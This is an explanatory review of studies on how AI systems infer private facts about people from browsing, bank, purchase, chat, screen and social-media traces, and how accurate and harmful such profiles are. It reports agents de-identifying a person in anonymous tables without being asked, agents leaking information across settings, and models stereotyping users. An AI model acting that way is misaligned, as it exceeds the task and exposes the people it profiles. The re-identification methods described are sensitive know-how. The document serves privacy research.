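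In a first test on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro found an average of 96 facts per person, and human checkers judged 93% of them correct. The agent took about 21 minutes and cost less than $3 per person. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all correct.

A second test used 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent, now running on GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of the facts about themselves. This is stronger evidence than the first test provided because the volunteers knew the answers. Three-quarters of them found information that someone had published without their consent.

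In the first test, most of the facts concerned achievements and online presence, which people and their employers deliberately publish. High accuracy on job titles and awards does not guarantee the same accuracy on debts or illnesses. Chen and colleagues also note that about half of their main participants were academics, who have an unusually large public record, and call the results a potential upper bound.

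The agent could still infer private circumstances from posts that were not sensitive individually. One volunteer's social media account showed regular visits to cafés near their workplace in one city, weekend posts from another city and frequent reviews of expensive restaurants. From these, the agent concluded where the volunteer's family home was, when they travelled there each week and roughly how wealthy they were. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed that the conclusions were right. Restaurant posts could give a misleading impression of other people's wealth, since few people post pictures of an ordinary dinner at home.

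Another common error is confusing the person with a stranger who has the same name. Chen and colleagues counted a fact as correct only if it was true and clearly about the right person. When they simply asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to research someone, with web search and reasoning turned on, under 4% of the roughly 17 facts it returned were correct. GPT-4o got 92% right under the same conditions but found only nine facts.

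### Why traces reveal more together

When several clues describe the same person, each one rules out some of the people who fit the others. Suppose an anonymous record comes from a city of 500,000 residents and shows that its owner has a job held by one resident in 2,000, which leaves 250 people. If it also shows that the owner belongs to a sailing club, as one resident in 50 does, five are left. If it shows that the owner moved to the city last year, as one in ten did, there is probably only one match. These numbers are made up, and the calculation treats the clues as unrelated. In practice clues often overlap, so it takes more of them to identify someone.

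Ko and colleagues measured this effect with film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave an agent a few of one person's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and asked it to find that person among 1,000 anonymous users. With two films, GPT-5 found the right person 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for an older hand-designed method. With eight films, GPT-5's rate rose to 99%. Searching among millions would be harder, but each extra film would still shrink the list of candidates.

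Combining clues also helps with inferences about someone whose name is already known. Nappies alone could be a gift or a purchase for a visiting grandchild. Mitsuhashi and colleagues point out that buying baby formula, nappies and a cot around the same time is far stronger evidence of a birth than buying any one of them, so their system looks for combinations of items as well as single purchases.

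A second kind of trace can supply information missing from the first. KeAi's *Integrating credit and debit data for enhanced insights into borrowing behavior* describes a study at a large Norwegian bank in which adding debit transactions improved predictions of missed credit card payments. A credit card balance shows what someone owes, while debit records show when they are paid and how much they spend right after. Ana's bank record and browser history complement each other in the same way.

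In the tool-call study, the model guessed better when all four tasks were linked to the same person. Travel requests might reveal a location, for example, and shopping requests a budget. Part of the gain may also come from the fact that some attributes tend to go together in the population. Duan and colleagues tested this effect separately by giving a model only the attributes it had already inferred, without the tool calls, and asking it to guess the rest. It was right 21.78% of the time, against 18.48% for blind guessing. A partial profile can therefore help fill in the gaps, but one wrong guess about someone's religion could lead to several other wrong guesses.

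Some agents link records without being asked. Ko and colleagues made up pairs of small tables, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in both. They asked agents for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 worked out who the shared person was in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. When asked outright to find a named person in the anonymous table, GPT-5 succeeded in 65% to 95% of cases.

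Some products now bring together traces that most people keep in separate places. ChatGPT can hold someone's chats, bank transactions and computer activity under one account. Nobody has published a test of what a model could infer from all three combined, and studies of a single kind of trace probably underestimate it.

| Trace | What it states outright | What it can suggest | Measured success | Common misreading |
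|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing and searches | Pages opened, words typed | Illness, legal or money worries, occupation | Ko and colleagues named 10 people from 40 histories chosen for their clues | The search was for someone else |
| Bank and card records | Date, amount, payee, direction | Job loss, a breakup, declining capacity | Trendl and colleagues found group differences up to ten years ahead | A payment has another purpose, or cash hides part of the picture |
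| Online purchases | Products bought | Pregnancy, a new child, disability | Mitsuhashi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.82 for pregnancy and 0.50 for job loss | The item was a gift |
| Assistants' tool calls | Details of requests and their results | Religion, citizenship, health | Duan and colleagues report 32.77% correct with four tasks linked, against 17.97% for blind guessing | The results list options the user never chose |
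| Chats | What the user typed | Goals, feelings, health, work | Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants | A question becomes a trait |
| Public posts | What the writer chose to publish | Home location, routine, wealth | Chen and colleagues report 92% of facts confirmed by the people concerned | The facts belong to a namesake |

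## How accurate are these profiles?

Mitsuhashi and colleagues could check a model's guesses about pregnancy against a survey. A GUM generates its own propositions about a user, and no survey covers most of them. Shaikh and colleagues therefore asked users to judge the propositions about themselves, in one study based on email and another based on screenshots.

### The two GUM studies

The email study had 18 participants with a median age of 26, most of them recruited at one university. Each exported the last 200 emails from their main Gmail inbox, leaving out promotions and social updates, and fed them to a GUM in order. They then marked 30 propositions as correct or incorrect, ten from the full GUM and ten from each of two cut-down versions. One version wrote propositions from each email alone, with no confidence scores. The other could revise old propositions but had access only to a recent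 batch of them, because it had no search.

Participants marked 76% of the full GUM's propositions as correct, compared with 73% and 74% for the cut-down versions. These differences are well within the margin of error. But when participants compared whole sets of propositions, the full GUM won 62% of its comparisons, while the version without search won 46% and the simplest version won 42%.

Every proposition with the top confidence score was correct, but there can't have been many of them, because Shaikh and colleagues spread the sample, which included 180 propositions from the full GUM, across the range of confidence scores. If 18 of those had the top score, a system that got one in seven such propositions wrong would still get all 18 right about 6% of the time. The 76% accuracy figure also comes from this balanced sample, so a real profile with a larger share of low-scoring guesses would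 probably be less accurate.

The researchers also told participants to skip any proposition that violated their privacy, and participants flagged seven of the 180. One person explained that the GUM had treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests and given the claim a fairly high confidence score. If they skipped it as instructed, the error was not counted against the GUM.

In the second study, five people ran the assistant Gumbo on their computers for five days. It only observed them on the first day, then made suggestions on the other four. They marked 79% of the sampled propositions as correct, with a margin of error of seven points. They readily accepted plain facts, such as where they worked or what they researched, and these generally had higher scores. They also accepted some personal judgements, including that one participant was unhappy with their job.

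Accuracy on sensitive claims could be much lower than the 79% average. Suppose 60 of 100 propositions are plain facts about work, and 57 of those (95%) are right. The average would then be 79% even if only 22 of the other 40 (55%) were right. This breakdown is hypothetical, but Shaikh and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for sensitive claims, so the 79% can't show how far to trust a proposition about someone's health or debts.

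### Testing the claim of good calibration

Shaikh and colleagues describe the GUM as well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Their evidence is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in proposition i, yᵢ is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, and n is the number of propositions. If a system assigns 0.7 to the claim that Ana lost her job, the claim adds 0.09 when it is true and 0.49 when it is false. Lower scores are better, and a perfect system scores 0. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence rather than exaggerating it.

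The GUM's Brier score was 0.17 in the email study and 0.28 in the screen study. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives 0.15 to 0.20 as typical for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The GUM's 0.17 falls within that range, but a Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. If 76% of the claims are true, a program that always answers 76% scores 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18, without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

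| | Email study | Screen study |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions marked correct | 76% | 79% |
| GUM's Brier score | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Score for always answering with the share marked correct | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Score for always answering 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The GUM's score of 0.17 has a margin of error of 0.03, so in the email study it did about as well as the constant answer. In the screen study it did much worse than the constant answer and slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The comparison with 79% is a little unfair because nobody knew that figure in advance, but answering 50% requires no knowledge.

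Shaikh and colleagues attribute most of the error to underconfidence. The GUM's Brier score in the screen study was 0.28, the same as if it had given every proposition a score of 0.45. Its actual scores varied, but we can calculate a minimum for how miscalibrated they were. A Brier score equals the constant program's score (0.17 here), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for giving true claims higher scores than false ones. The penalty is the average squared gap between each score and the accuracy of the propositions that received it. It must have been at least 0.28 − 0.17 = 0.11, which corresponds to a typical gap of about a third on a scale from 0 to 1. That is poor calibration, even if the errors were on the cautious side. The instruction to reserve high scores for explicit evidence probably explains part of the gap, because it leads the GUM to give low scores to true but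 indirect inferences.

Shaikh and colleagues prefer underconfidence, because an overconfident system might act on preferences that the user doesn't have. That is reasonable for an assistant deciding when to interrupt, but less reassuring for someone reading their own profile. The uncomfortably accurate propositions often had low confidence scores, so a user who sees "unhappy with their job" at 0.3 may take it for a wild guess.

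The scores can still be useful for ranking, since the propositions at the top of the scale were all correct in the email study. The search step seems important for keeping the scores informative, because the version of the GUM without it scored 0.36. Its propositions were about as accurate as the full GUM's, but its confidence scores were misleading as probabilities.

### Similar ratings for different systems

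In both studies, users judged the accuracy themselves, and users tend to rate quite different systems similarly. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) tested Tempo, which infers people's long-term goals from screenshots. Fourteen people ran it on their laptops for a week. The full system organised their activity into a hierarchy and used a questionnaire about their lives. One reduced version had no questionnaire, and another had neither the questionnaire nor the hierarchy. Participants rated 80% of the full system's goals as accurate, compared with 79% for each reduced version.

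Participants' answers to other questions did differ between versions. They felt that 87% of the full system's goals reflected their priorities, compared with 73% without the questionnaire, and they found the sets of goals more representative of their lives when the system used the hierarchy. So accuracy ratings of nearly 80% may be what a competent language model gets for almost any plausible account of someone's week. ChatGPT users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues likewise judged 77% of inferences accurate.

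A larger study with fewer personal ties produced lower ratings. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) recruited 465 Americans through a paid research platform for *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. Their app, PRIVA-SEE, collected calendar entries, contacts, current location and ten photos from each person's phone. A vision model analysed the photos, and Llama 3.3 70B, the GUM's text model, analysed the rest. The system then chose five inferences per person that seemed sensitive, specific and accurate.

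| Participants' rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Even if "somewhat accurate" counts as correct, the total is about 66%, roughly ten points below the email study's figure. Possible reasons for the gap are that PRIVA-SEE looked for sensitive claims, had only a few minutes and one batch of data, and did not revise anything. Radway and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on what a large company could do. They also cite earlier research in which major data brokers were right only 24.4% of the time about people's sex and age group.

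About 24% of PRIVA-SEE's inferences concerned the user "or someone close to them". One was that the user or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition. This wording makes a claim easier to confirm, since the child could belong to a close relative or friend.

### The Barnum effect

Vague statements feel accurate because most people can think of something in their own life that fits. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, or the Forer effect after Bertram Forer, who demonstrated it in 1949. He gave his students what looked like individual results from a personality test. Every student had the same text, and most thought it described them well.

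Flattery strengthens the effect, and so does believing that a description is personal. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) links high ratings for such statements to people's willingness to accept positive feedback about themselves. According to *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people often prefer a supposedly personalised description to a general one even when the two are identical. In that paper's own experiment, positive wording made fictitious AI predictions seem more valid, personalised, reliable and useful.

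*Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines posts on Chinese social media about telling fortunes with the chatbot DeepSeek. Many users who took a clear position called the readings highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The study attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits and overlook what doesn't. People also have more reason to post about a striking success than about a failure.

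One GUM participant suggested using the GUM "instead of asking for zodiac signs or MBTIs" (Myers-Briggs personality types), and others compared it to BuzzFeed personality quizzes. In the email study, participants rated the propositions' general accuracy 6.47 out of 7 on average, although they had marked nearly a quarter of the propositions as wrong.

Several propositions that participants marked as correct would fit most adults with an email account, such as that the user values their privacy or knows that investments can lose money. Others were specific, such as that the user was annoyed by notifications from Academia.edu, a site for sharing research papers. Participants also accepted unflattering claims, including that one of them was struggling to fix bugs in their research project. So the Barnum effect can't explain all of the GUM's accuracy, though the studies weren't designed to measure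 how much of it the effect does explain.

A control group of propositions could measure how much of this accuracy comes from statements that fit almost anyone. Each participant would rate propositions from their own GUM mixed with some from another participant's, without knowing which were which. If people accepted 76% of their own and 30% of the stranger's, the GUM would have learned a lot about them. If they accepted 65% of the stranger's, most of the 76% would come from generic statements. The strangers should be similar in age and occupation, because otherwise people could reject many propositions based on those differences alone. The cut-down versions of the GUM can't serve as this control, since they read the same person's email.

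Another option is a line-up, in which participants try to pick their own profile out of five. Guessing succeeds one time in five. Researchers could also add reversed propositions, such as "the user rarely plans ahead" alongside "the user plans ahead", to catch people who agree with everything.

People can also reject a true claim about themselves because it embarrasses them or because they have never thought about it. One Tempo participant said the system used descriptions that they would never have chosen for themselves but might adopt. *DRACULA* (2026) tested predictions of which steps people would want a research assistant to take. A person's past choices were the best guide to their later ones, and rules written by a GPT model predicted people's choices better than rules they wrote themselves. So what users say about themselves is good evidence of where they work, but weaker evidence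 of their habits and preferences.

### True claims without evidence

A proposition can be true even if the system had no good reason to believe it. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often models make claims about a user that the evidence doesn't support. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people. For example, one person was a software engineer who had gone rock climbing and whose cat had knocked over their coffee. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's home. Another model sorted the resulting 143,616 claims by how well the three facts supported them.

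About 42% of the claims were based on a stereotype or had no basis. The rate ranged from 35% to 49% across models, and from 27% for presents to 58% for descriptions of the home. A human checked 400 of the model's labels and agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

Some of these unsupported claims would happen to be true, and a real user would probably mark them as correct. Dash and colleagues checked ChatGPT's memories against users' own words, which is closer to this kind of test, and found far fewer unsupported claims. The tasks in *The Personalization Mirage* practically require models to invent details, such as describing an apartment from a fact about a cat. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer and explain why, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. A GUM also writes out its reasoning before each proposition,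 so its error rate is probably closer to these figures than to 42%. The greater danger may come later, when an assistant uses the profile to write something and fills in the gaps.

Sun and colleagues also asked each model to label its own claims. Within most models, these labels were a fairly good guide to which answers went furthest beyond the evidence. However, the models whose labels indicated the least over-inference tended to over-infer the most. This pattern is uncertain because the comparison covered only 12 models. These results are another reason to use a system's confidence to rank its own claims, but not to compare it with other systems.

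### Predicting what people do next

Researchers can also test a user model without asking the user anything, by checking whether it predicts what the person does next. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) did this with a month of phone screenshots from 20 people. A vision model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The researchers then trained a separate model, LongNAP, on each person's first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. LongNAP read 16 recent actions, searched its notes on the person's past and predicted the next eight actions, which usually covered about two minutes.

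Another language model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what happened. LongNAP averaged 0.38, against 0.27 for the best alternative, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash given examples from the user's past. A score of 0.5 roughly means the prediction got the main activity right but missed details, and 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions reached it. The researchers estimated confidence by checking how closely 20 attempts at the same prediction agreed. Confidence helped rank predictions, as it did with the GUM, but only 25.9% of the most confident tenth reached 0.5.

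These figures are much lower than 76%, but the task is much harder. A proposition such as "the user likes cricket" can be true all month, whereas predicting the next action means working out whether the user will open the cricket video now. Some people are also easier to predict than others, with average scores ranging from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two people with the highest score used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys, so a model can predict someone's next action well with very little information about their life.

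People are not very good at this task either. In *NextMe-800*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded about 800 hours of video from glasses that one volunteer wore over 126 days. They tested models on this footage and on a smaller set from six other people. The leading models scored between 0.35 and 0.38 at predicting the next event, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Repeating the last event scored 0.21. On just 24 test points, the volunteer's own predictions were about as good as the strongest models', and other people scored lower.

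Most of the benefit of the person's history came from the last 100 events, and another month of history helped little. The test therefore mainly measures how well a model predicts the next steps in what someone is already doing, and it is a weak test of claims about lasting circumstances, such as debt or illness.

Confidence can also be badly wrong when a model predicts behaviour. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tests whether models can predict which items Luxembourgish users will like online. A small 8-billion-parameter model was right 53.6% of the time, while a rule based only on how often each user had liked things before was right 59.0% of the time. The model's average confidence was 0.75 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong, so its confidence was little help in identifying the correct predictions. Its Brier score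 of 0.29 is close to the GUM's in the screen study, but its error came from overconfidence.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) uses public records from markets where people bet on events, covering 2,000 users and about 1.5 million trades. Information about a user's past decisions improved predictions, but the benefit depended on how the system used that history, and the ranking of models changed with the task and the measure. A single score for how well a model predicts users' decisions would therefore be misleading.

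A test better suited to profiles would measure whether a proposition predicts a person's behavior over the following weeks. If a GUM includes the proposition that Ana is looking for a job, she should return to job sites this month more often than similar people whose profiles lack it. Researchers could check this from her later browsing, without asking her to rate anything.

### Who took part, and what the screen missed

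The participants in both GUM studies were unusually easy to observe. In the email study, 14 of the 18 participants had a bachelor's degree and three had a master's. In the screen study, all five had degrees and knew the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance. One said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." The university's ethics board limited the screen study to five people to reduce the possible harm from Gumbo's mistakes. Shaikh and colleagues expect their results to apply best to technical users who are familiar with AI.

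Researchers do much of their work on a laptop, so their screens reveal a lot about it. A nurse or a builder may leave few traces there apart from shopping and films, and a GUM would have to guess more. Friends of the researchers may also have given kinder ratings than strangers would. PRIVA-SEE's sample was much broader, but about half of the eligible people did not agree to take part, and 29% of those who did earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8% of Americans.

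Accuracy ratings also don't measure what a profile leaves out. One email participant said the messages in that account were "not representative of my life". A Gumbo user regretted that the system couldn't see their phone activity. The goals Tempo inferred leaned towards work, probably because people used their laptops mostly for work. When Tempo participants rated whether the full system's set of goals reflected what mattered to them, the average was only 0.57 on a scale from −3 to 3.

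If Ana's manager fired her over the phone and she told only her sister, in person, a screen observer might record an ordinary week at work. Ana could mark every proposition in her profile as correct even though the profile would omit the most important fact about her week.

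## What harm can a wrong inference do, and what harm a correct one?

A more accurate profile can do more harm. If a system wrongly infers that Ana is pregnant, she may get useless adverts, but if it is right, her employer could learn about the pregnancy before she has told anyone.

Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 ChatGPT users to judge inferences drawn from their own chats, and identified three types of concern. Misrepresentation means that the inference is wrong. Exposure means that it correctly reveals something the person wanted to keep hidden. Secondary use means that a correct inference turns up in a setting where it does not belong.

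### Eighteen users and 215 inferences

Each participant exported their ChatGPT history, and software modelled on the GUM drew inferences from up to 100 recent conversations. To save time, it read at most four of the user's messages per conversation, taken from the beginning and end. Participants spent about 15 minutes browsing the inferences, each linked to the messages behind it. They picked one that stood out in each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. The software added the inference it rated most sensitive from the rest of each category. This gave 12 inferences per person, except for one participant who had only one about relationships.

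Participants rated each inference from 1 to 5 for accuracy and comfort, among other scales. They rated 77% of the inferences 4 or 5 for accuracy, and their average comfort rating was 4.0. Asked afterwards how they felt, they gave average ratings of 4.33 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset". Even so, 14 of the 18 participants rated their comfort with at least one inference 1 or 2.

Wrong inferences made participants uncomfortable more often than correct ones did. Participants rated about 34 inferences 1 or 2 for accuracy, and they found 22 of those uncomfortable, or roughly two-thirds. They found 15 of the 166 accurate inferences uncomfortable, or 9%.

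Comfort was lowest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising, a combination that Monteiro and colleagues call the "creepy corner".

| Participants' rating of the inference | Inferences | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The link between intrusiveness and discomfort is partly a matter of definition, since people would hardly call an inference intrusive if they were comfortable with it. The effect of surprise is more informative. Surprise still predicted lower comfort in a statistical model that also included intrusiveness ratings.

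When people expected an inference, they objected to the system having that information, but when an inference surprised them, they asked how the system could have made it. The software inferred that one woman might be socially isolated, and she reacted with "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't think the inference was wrong or that she had typed something she shouldn't have, but she hadn't expected anyone to reach that conclusion from her earlier chats. Someone in her position can't tell what else her messages reveal, so she doesn't know what to leave out next time.

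Most users of commercial products never see such a list. An inference can surprise them only when a product acts on it, for example by showing an advert, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that they are comfortable with their profiles.

The study had only 18 participants, all living in the United States, and they were fairly young and very familiar with AI. They had to be willing to let software search their chat history, so they were probably more relaxed about inferences than most people. Choosing half of the inferences for their sensitivity biases the results toward greater concern. The study measured reactions to inferences on a private screen, and nobody lost a job or an insurance policy because of one, so it can't show how common such harms are. It also can't show what ChatGPT itself infers.

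### When the inference is wrong

Text that a user pastes into a chat can easily cause errors. When one participant pasted in a description of a job they were applying for, the software treated a detail from it as a fact about them. It gave another participant the wrong name because of unrelated content, and it treated a third participant's single request as a lasting habit. Some inferences came from messages another person had typed into a shared account.

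The same kind of error can give someone another person's circumstances. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One participant did research for clients, and the assistant began to treat a client's details as the participant's own. It recorded them as working for organisations where they did not work. If a client had been in debt, the assistant could have recorded the debt as the participant's and taken it into account when advising them on a mortgage.

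A true fact can also mislead if the assistant applies it everywhere. Another participant had mentioned that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. Whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it also said to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. The participant gave up correcting it and now scrolls past the advice.

The harm can be much worse when the inferred circumstance has ended. BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss* reports that Sammi Claxon searched online for answers about her pregnancy and soon began to see pregnancy adverts. She had a miscarriage in 2021 and four more over the next three years. She kept seeing the adverts while looking for support on social media, and eventually left the platforms to protect her mental health. Hayley Dawe, who lost twins, filmed four pregnancy adverts in just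 over 20 seconds of her Facebook feed. She marked some as spam but was still seeing others three weeks later.

Meta, which owns Facebook, said its systems "aren't perfect" and that it continues to improve them. The article does not explain why the adverts continued, but a loss probably leaves weaker traces than a pregnancy. Expectant parents buy particular products, but after a miscarriage someone may buy nothing unusual and may stay in the same online groups or search for words that also appear in pregnancy searches.

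A system that detected the miscarriage would have the facts right, but it would hold something even more private than the pregnancy. Claxon might well have preferred the system to drop the subject without working out why. A product can do this by letting people switch off a topic, but Dawe found that pregnancy was not on Facebook's list of topics she could ask to avoid.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

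An average accuracy figure can hide large differences between people. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) tests whether language models can tell people's characteristics from their posts. Claude identified race correctly 79% of the time, but 79% of the people were White, so a program that called everyone White would have been just as accurate overall while getting every non-White person's race wrong. Claude may not have answered this way, but the average accuracy doesn't show whether it did.

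*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a related task, naming the author of a quotation, and reports that the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet was about 10% higher for White authors than for Black authors. The gap for private users could be larger or smaller, because the test covers people whose words are on record, and fame may help a model recognise them.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested how models respond to stereotypes in 14,000 simulated conversations. Each simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating their age, gender, race or social class, and then asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or their own character. Some questions contained a stereotype. For example, a user might say their friends joked about them being lazy, which the researchers had listed as a stereotype of people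 with low social and economic status. The researchers examined the internal states of three small open models and the models' answers to questions about the user.

When users had not stated their background, all three models inferred it from stereotypes, especially for gender and race. For some groups, they did so even when the user had said otherwise. In one conversation, Gemma inferred that a man discussing clothing design was a woman. Adjusting the model's internal state towards what the user had said largely corrected the problem. The users were simulated from templates, and real conversations contain many other clues, so these results show a tendency in small models but not how often a real profile would be wrong.

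A wrong stereotype in Rich's Grundy program meant recommending a dull novel, but a chatbot's assumptions about a user can affect the quality of all its answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier tests in which researchers put a short biography of the user before each factual question. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B gave less accurate answers if the biography described someone with little education, weak English or a foreign background. They also withheld information and condescended more often. A system might infer from someone's spelling that they left school early, and save a note of it. If later models react to that note as these did to the biographies, then whether or not the note is true, the person could get worse answers about a benefit claim without knowing that the note exists.

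An agent with a longer memory of a person may still stereotype them. In a preliminary experiment, *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a demographic profile together with statements of values presented as the agent's memory. A measure of how alike its answers became rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The paper concludes that agents should store a person's individual history instead of demographic labels. The GUM keeps the original observations, but its general propositions could act as labels.

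Shaikh and colleagues report that none of their participants raised concerns about bias. This is weak evidence that the system is unbiased, because someone who sees only their own profile can't tell whether it makes more mistakes about people like them. Shaikh and colleagues warn that the GUM is built on biased models and call for careful testing before anyone deploys it.

### When the inference is right but unwelcome

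The participants in the Gumbo trial reacted in different ways to the personal judgements they had marked as correct. One, whom the GUM described as unhappy with their job, found such claims entertaining and did not take them seriously. Another, whom it described as struggling to fix bugs in a research project, found the claims judgmental. A third read that they might be stressed by unread emails and said, "I felt so validated by that." A fourth wanted to hide all propositions about their abilities, even true ones.

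The unhappy employee also said they would never have installed Gumbo without knowing and trusting the researcher, so their relaxed reaction depended on who held the information. If the GUM had belonged to their employer, the same proposition could have kept them from being promoted.

Seeing a fact in writing can be uncomfortable even if nobody else reads it. A participant in the GUM's email study called one proposition "not wrong per se" but weird to see written down. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, one woman's chats led to an inference about her perseverance while she was caring for someone and taking demanding courses. The inference reminded her of those struggles, and she was startled to realise how much she had told OpenAI.

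*Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) describes a user who found that their AI companion had stored notes about their trauma and social anxiety, and the companion's constant presence became unbearable. Another user compared such stored memories to being under surveillance at home while talking to friends.

Other people objected because of what could happen if the information spread. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study felt violated by an inference about legal records and gender identity, and mentioned the political climate. Another did not want a system to hold details of unpublished research. A participant in the Gumbo study was uncomfortable that the system had saved inferences on sensitive topics. Its privacy filter had allowed this because the participant had viewed these topics and discussed them with others. The participant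 wanted the filter to apply a stricter standard than their own behaviour implied.

An inference can reveal a secret through the product's behaviour, without anyone gaining access to the profile. According to the BBC's *Facebook to stop targeting ads at UK woman after legal fight*, when Tanya O'Carroll became pregnant in 2017, her Facebook adverts changed within weeks to show babies and motherhood, before she had told people in her private life. A colleague who glanced at her phone could have guessed that she was pregnant. Meta says that advertisers can target only groups of at least 100 people, which limits what an advertiser learns about one woman but does not stop the adverts from appearing on her screen.

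Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues also objected to accurate inferences that were unnecessary. Of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate, they considered 23 of little use for the system to know. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or feelings. A single personal question in a work account can lead to such an inference.

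### When a correct inference turns up elsewhere

Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use an inference and for what. Monteiro and colleagues asked how comfortable they were with ChatGPT's provider using inferences to improve conversations, advertisers using them to choose adverts, and outside tools using them to act on the user's behalf.

| Who would use the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
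|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Third-party tools | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Participants said they had chosen ChatGPT and accepted the trade-off, but had no such arrangement with advertisers. Even the nine with strong privacy concerns gave the platform an average rating of 3.56. The rating for third-party tools is harder to interpret because about half of the participants did not clearly distinguish these tools from advertisers, and one asked what the term meant. Each question also combined a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show how people would feel about, for example, the platform itself using an inference for advertising. This now matters in practice because OpenAI has introduced adverts in ChatGPT that are personalised based on the conversation.

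An inference can appear in the wrong setting even within a single product. Taheri and colleagues interviewed someone who kept separate Gemini personas for nutrition and mental health. When this person asked for somewhere to have dinner with a friend, Gemini said that a suggestion did not fit their diet. This was only irritating, but if information from the mental health persona had appeared while the friend was looking at the screen, it would also have exposed something private.

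Another participant had described their disability in the assistant's instructions and later applied for an internship at the company that makes it. After a quick rejection, they wondered whether the company had read their chat history. Nothing suggests that it had, and companies often reject applicants quickly. But the participant had no way to check, so telling the assistant about their disability left them with a doubt they couldn't resolve.

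An assistant that writes on a user's behalf can also disclose the user's circumstances by accident. *InferPriv* (2026) examines assistants that use their memory to answer ordinary messages. Suppose a conference organiser asks a guest which hotel and sessions would suit them. The assistant replies that the guest needs a fridge in the room and can't attend on Tuesday or Thursday mornings, when they have treatment at a nearby clinic. The organiser could probably guess that the guest is ill, even though the assistant didn't mention an illness. *InferPriv* treats any such inference by the recipient as a privacy violation, because nobody can undo it.

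Agents that work across several applications make similar mistakes. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on tasks involving email, calendars and to-do lists, where information from one setting would be inappropriate in another. Twelve leaked such information in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. The researchers designed the scenarios to test this weakness, so the rate in everyday use may be lower, but the agents were among the most capable available.

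Users may not know who receives their data. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that the privacy policies of three chatbots listed some outside companies but omitted Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service that received the text of conversations.

### Tailored persuasion

A profile of someone's worries can help a company decide what to say to them. Dash and colleagues describe two memories that ChatGPT stored, one about a user's fear of failure, particularly in major career decisions, and one about a user who relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little immediate access to their doctors and not much money. The first would be useful to anyone selling career courses, and the second to anyone selling an unproven treatment.

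A company could make a small change to Gumbo's software, keeping the profile and the rule for interrupting but replacing the benefit to the user with its own expected profit. If the profile recorded that Ana was short of money, a helpful version might suggest checking her late salary with the payroll office, while a commercial version might offer her an expensive loan when she was most likely to accept.

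*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that users' main fears included others using remembered information to build detailed profiles for malicious or commercial purposes. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants feared that advertisers would exploit whatever a person always struggled with. Another worried less about visible adverts than about a system that quietly changed how it talked to them. A change of tone in a friendly conversation is harder to notice than an advert, which has a label and a seller.

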